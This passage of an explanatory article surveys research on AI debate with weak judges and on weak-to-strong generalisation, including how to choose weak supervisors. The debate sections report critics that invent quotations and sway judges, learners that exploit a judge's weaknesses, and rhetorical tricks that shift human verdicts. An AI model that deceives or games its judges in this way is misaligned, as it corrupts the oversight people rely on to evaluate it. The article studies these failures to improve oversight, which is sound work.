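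With the weakened judge, the baseline degraded fastest, debate with a critique did better, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal did best. The learner's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's with a critique alone, but it declined at about the same rate, and the learner became nearly as accurate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a lower level slows learning.

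That conclusion rests on one comparison, but the evidence on rebuttals fits it. In Elasky and colleagues' original study, rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's verdicts. A developer who relied on that test would leave rebuttals out, yet they protected the weakened judge during training. They didn't help the normal judge, because a critique alone already kept it stable.

The debates that protected the weakened judge were not especially honest. When the solver had no chance to rebut, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. When the solver could rebut, it answered in bold type and capitals and accused the critic of errors, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers keep only the solver's first answer,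 but they worry that restricting a critic that hacks the judge may suppress valid objections.

A developer can still use a judge's score on fixed answers to rule out a judge that a critic cannot help. To find out whether a judge's accuracy will last, the developer needs to do a short training run on problems with known answers and measure the judge's MCC at several checkpoints. The developer also needs a run without the critic, because otherwise stable accuracy might only mean that the learner had not yet found the judge's weaknesses.

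### Human judges and tasks without answer keys

Replacing the model judge with a person would change which errors a model could learn to exploit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single advocate did not help. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

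Rhetorical tricks can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Rewriting one side's arguments to include jargon, fallacies, extra length or a misleading emphasis on early information moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average trick may have a smaller effect.

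In both studies, the debaters had never trained against the people who judged them. Carro and colleagues measured their gain in accuracy before any such training, and nobody knows how much of it would remain after thousands of updates that reward whatever persuades people. The 8.6-point shift came from tricks that researchers chose in advance, and a model in training could search for better ones.

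Without an answer key, it is harder to tell whether debate training is working. Kenton and colleagues did not train on the key in their main debate runs, but they needed it to see that the baseline was failing and that debate with word limits was not. A developer working on research plans or essays, without a key, could still notice a critic that wins almost every debate. It would be much harder to detect a judge that slowly becomes less accurate while the two sides win equally often. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the ground truth. That would work only where the stronger judge is reliable, and it may be harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones in open-ended tasks than in mathematics.

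## Choosing a weaker model to supply labels

A weak model can supervise a stronger learner by judging or critiquing what the learner writes. It can also answer the questions itself, and the learner then trains to reproduce those answers. The learner often ends up more accurate than its supervisor, even though perfect imitation would copy the supervisor's mistakes too. Researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalisation.

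*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* established the effect for language models. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. In almost every pairing, the larger model beat the smaller one that had labelled its training data. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels.

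Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the larger model recovered almost none of the gap when the smallest supervisors labeled its training data. When trained as a reward model for ChatGPT's answers, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues think the larger model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that the labels mainly showed it which task to perform. So they added a term to the training objective that rewards the learner for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest learner, this raised the share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the models had learned from text written by people who could do these tasks well, so the results may be too optimistic about skills that no person has.

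### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. When they flipped labels at random, the learner became much more accurate than the labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. When the learner could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, it improved little. In an extreme test, they added the weak model's answer to each question, so the learner only had to copy it. The learner then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

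Selecting more accurate labels did not reliably help either. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of all its labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. This selection discarded at least 80% of the examples, which may have cancelled the benefit.

### The error that a learner inherits

Later theory explains why the kind of mistake matters so much. The clearest case is a learner that predicts a number, trains to minimise squared error, and can represent only some functions, such as straight lines or weighted sums of a fixed set of features. The labels are g = f + e, where f is the truth and e is the supervisor's error. For any function h, ‖h‖² is the average of h² over all inputs.

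With enough labels, the learner settles on the representable function closest to g. This is the projection of g, written Pg. Any function splits into its projection and a remainder Q, and the product of the remainder with any representable function averages to zero. The learner's error is therefore

$$Pg-f=(Pf+Pe)-(Pf+Qf)=Pe-Qf.$$

The product of Pe and Qf averages to zero, so squaring leaves no cross term:

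$$\|Pg-f\|^2=\|Qf\|^2+\|Pe\|^2.$$

The term ‖Qf‖² is the error the learner would have even with perfect labels. The term ‖Pe‖² is the part of the supervisor's error that the learner can represent, and the rest of that error does not affect the learner.

For example, suppose a learner can represent only straight lines, and the true values lie on one. Two supervisors label the same four inputs.

| Input | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | Mean squared error |
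|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor X's error | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Supervisor Y's error | +1.41 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +1.41 | 2 |

The best straight line through X's errors is flat at zero, so a learner trained on X's labels recovers the truth exactly. A learner trained on Y's labels predicts 1.41 too much everywhere, so its error is 2, the same as Y's. X is therefore the better teacher, even though it is half as accurate as Y. If the truth also had a curve that the learner could not fit, leaving it with an error of at least 1, the learner trained on X's labels would have an error of 1. The one trained on Y's labels would have an error of 3, which is worse than Y's own.

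### Two worlds with equally accurate supervisors

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) apply this identity to a developer choosing among several weak supervisors. They describe two worlds, each with two supervisors and a learner's floor of 2.

| World | Supervisor's error | Part the learner can represent | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
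| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both worlds, but the learners' average error is 3 in world A and 6 in world B. Picking the more accurate supervisor would be the right choice in world B but would double the learner's error in world A.

Knowing more about the supervisors' errors does not solve the problem. Even if the developer knows the size of every supervisor's error and how far each pair of errors overlaps, as Li and Cai suppose, the learner's error can still lie anywhere from its floor to its floor plus the supervisor's whole error. Forecasters often combine forecasts by weighting them according to their errors. If the developer combines labels this way, the gap between the learner's error and its floor can be arbitrarily many times larger than it would be with the best weighting.

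The identity holds only if the learner projects. Many real learners also shrink their predictions, because of regularisation or early stopping, and for them wrong labels can be better than correct ones. Li and Cai give an example in which the truth is 1 and the learner outputs half of the label it receives. A correct label leads to a prediction of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25, while a supervisor that wrongly answers 2 leads the learner to predict 1, with no error.

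### What unlabelled data cannot show

A developer normally sees only the supervisors' answers, not their errors. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which supervisor teaches better. Their proof uses two cases that look identical without true answers. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The learner can represent weighted sums of u and z, but nothing that involves v. The supervisors answer

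$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v,$$

so the learners they train predict 2u + z and −2u + z.

| Truth | Supervisor 1's error | Its learner's error | Supervisor 2's error | Its learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained learners are the same in both rows, but a different supervisor is the better teacher in each. Any method that chooses a teacher using only this information will therefore do no better than a coin flip in at least one row. The more accurate supervisor is the better teacher here, but the developer can't tell which one is more accurate either. The developer can see from the supervisors' disagreements how their errors differ, but can't see any error they share.

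### How many clean labels settle the choice

A modest number of true answers can fill this gap. If s₁ and s₂ are the predictions of two trained learners, the difference between their errors is

$$\|s_1-f\|^2-\|s_2-f\|^2=\|s_1\|^2-\|s_2\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(s_1-s_2)\big].$$

Only the last term involves the truth, and it depends on the truth only where the two learners' predictions differ. With m supervisors, there are at most m − 1 such unknown numbers to estimate. Li and Cai show that if a developer uses n clean labels to decide how much weight each supervisor gets, the learner's expected error exceeds that of the best weighting by at most

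$$\frac{v^2 d}{n},\qquad d\le m-1,$$

where v² bounds the average squared size of a label at any input. With five supervisors and v² = 1, a hundred clean labels keep the expected excess to 0.04 or less. The number of labels does not grow with the size of the learner. Li and Cai also prove, for labels with Gaussian noise, that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

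Whether a learner will beat its own supervisor is a separate question, and the number of labels needed to answer it depends on the size of the learner's gain over the supervisor. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

These guarantees cover squared error and a single linear learner shared by all supervisors, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen model. The theory only approximates full fine-tuning of a language model. Li and Cai's experiments are all simulations and mostly check the predicted rates. In one set of supervisors they constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the learner was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors' errors have that kind of structure.

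The formula suggests a test for classifiers that needs few true answers. A developer can train a learner on each supervisor's labels, then get true answers only for the questions where the learners disagree. If two learners disagree on 8% of 2,000 questions, 160 true answers are enough to find which one scores higher on the whole set.

### Misfit as a measure of the gain

Before Li and Cai, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had linked the gain to something that a developer can measure without true answers. The misfit is the trained learner's error on the supervisor's own labels. They prove that

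$$\text{learner's error}\;\le\;\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit},$$

provided that the learner can represent the truth and that a mixture of any two functions it can represent is also one it can represent. For the projecting learner above, the result follows from the identity. If the floor is zero, the misfit is ‖Qe‖², exactly the error that the learner discards. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, with the KL divergence between the two models as the misfit.

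A large misfit is a good sign only if the learner can represent the truth, because otherwise the misfit also includes error that the learner would make even with correct labels. When Charikar and colleagues trained the weaker model on the stronger one's labels, the misfit matched the learner's loss in accuracy relative to its supervisor. The same happened when both models had little pretraining data, because the larger model then had worse features than the smaller one.

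They also used misfit to choose between supervisors. Eight small models supplied labels for predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and a much larger model trained on each set. They subtracted each learner's misfit from its supervisor's error and picked the learner with the lowest result. This was the best of the eight, with a true error of 1.07, compared with 1.24 for the worst. But its supervisor was also the largest, so a developer who chose by size would have done equally well. The method also requires the supervisor's true error, so a developer would still need clean labels.

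### Supervisors that know different things

For language models, there is evidence that supervisors teach better when their mistakes differ from the learner's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often their answers agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}.$$

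A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues measured κ before training, then trained three learners of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion. They used 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

Across the 180 runs, similarity and the learner's gain had a correlation of −0.85. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and learner, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is still clearly different from zero but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They point out that they did not change a model's similarity while keeping its ability fixed, so they cannot say that dissimilarity causes the gain.

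| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learner before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Learner trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Learner trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The small supervisors had already trained on the tasks, so they were more accurate than the untrained learners. The learner's improvement therefore probably came partly from the supervisor's knowledge, not only from knowledge the learner already had. To separate the two, Goel and colleagues looked at test questions on which the supervisor and a learner trained on correct labels gave different answers. The learner trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% right on questions where only the supervisor was right, and 71.9% on questions where only the learner trained on correct labels was right. Both sources seem to matter, though some of the 42.2% may come from chance differences between training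 runs.

Such supervisors may become harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable models from different developers were, the more similar their mistakes were.

### More labels and longer training can undo the gain

How much a learner trains also affects what it can represent. Burns and colleagues saw large learners improve at first, then get worse as they began to reproduce the supervisor's errors, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required true labels.

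*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a similar early gain is possible in a small neural network. The supervisor can use only easy patterns, while the learner can also use hard ones. With plenty of data, the learner reaches almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. In the paper's simulations, training the learner until it fitted every label raised its error back to about the supervisor's level.

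The number of labels can have the same effect. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a supervisor and a learner that are identical linear models, trained to completion in the same way. With few labels, the learner lacks the information to copy the supervisor exactly, and what it fails to copy can be mostly noise. The learner beats the supervisor only when the number of labels is within a certain range, because too few leave out too much of the truth and too many pass on the supervisor's noise. They cite a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain in real language models too.

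A developer therefore needs to compare weak supervisors using the number of labels and the length of training planned for the real run. A supervisor that looks better after a short trial may make errors that the learner has not yet started to copy.

### When a strong teacher's correct answers teach poorly

Strong teachers often help small learners. One reason, shown for linear regression in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that a strong teacher's labels can reveal faint patterns that the learner could not tell from noise in the raw data. But the strongest teacher is not always the best. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trained five base models on answers from 20 different models and found that larger, stronger models did not reliably produce better learners. *Small Models Struggle to Learn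 from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that learners of up to 3 billion parameters often gained more from short, simple solutions than from long ones or from those of larger teachers.

An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that the problem can occur even when the teacher stays the same. All the labels were correct and the number of examples was fixed, but the examples varied in difficulty. Including harder examples improved small models up to a point and then made them worse. The decline generally began when the training set included questions too hard for a model of that size to fit.

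Imitation involves no scores, so low reward variance cannot be the cause here. When a learner imitates a token, the push on that token's logit is one minus the probability that the learner already gives it. A solution to which a small learner gives low probability therefore produces a strong push. The more likely problem is that the learner is trained to write steps that it cannot carry out by itself.

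The identity for projecting learners does not explain these failures either. Under that identity, perfect labels always reach the floor, which is the lowest possible error. A correct teacher can be worse than another only if the learner is not a projecting learner, like the one that halves its labels. Real small models differ from projecting learners because they train for a limited time on a limited number of examples, and because they imitate whole solutions when many different solutions can be correct.

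### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Imitation pulls the learner towards the answers it sees, so poor answers can make a good learner worse. Training on pairs of answers avoids this. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, treating the larger model's as better. They used these pairs to preference-tune an 8-billion-parameter learner. On 11 standard tests, the learner matched Tulu 3, a model built from the same base with help from much stronger models such as GPT-4o.

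Direct preference optimisation shows how this is possible. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, each update moves the learner's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^+|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-|x).$$

In preference training, what the two answers share largely cancels out, and the learner moves in the direction of their difference. Suppose the learner's own answers have a padding level of 1, the preferred weak answers 2 and the rejected ones 4. Imitating the preferred answers would raise the learner's level towards 2. Preference training pushes towards less padding, so the level can fall below 1, even though no answer in the data has so little. The cancellation also means that the pairs cannot correct a flaw that both weak models share equally.

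This result shows that the quality of individual answers is a poor guide to the value of a comparison between them. It does not show that an inaccurate overseer can teach well, because the overseer here is the rule that the larger model's answer is better, and that rule may well be right about most pairs.

### Is there a common cause?

Only one explanation considered here covers all three cases, and it is a broad one. The value of feedback depends on which parts of it the learner picks up. A strong learner can improve on a weak supervisor because it doesn't learn some of the supervisor's errors. If a small learner does badly with a strong teacher, the reason can be that it fails to learn the correct reasoning. With pairs, flaws shared by both members of a pair cancel before they can affect the learner. The theorem that different learners need different reward models is a similar result about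 scores, but the mechanism there is variance.

This explanation does not give a single number for ranking supervisors. Misfit comes closest, but it can be large both when a learner discards its supervisor's errors and when it cannot follow a correct supervisor. A developer needs true answers to tell these cases apart, and learns more by using those answers to test the trained learners than to test the supervisors.
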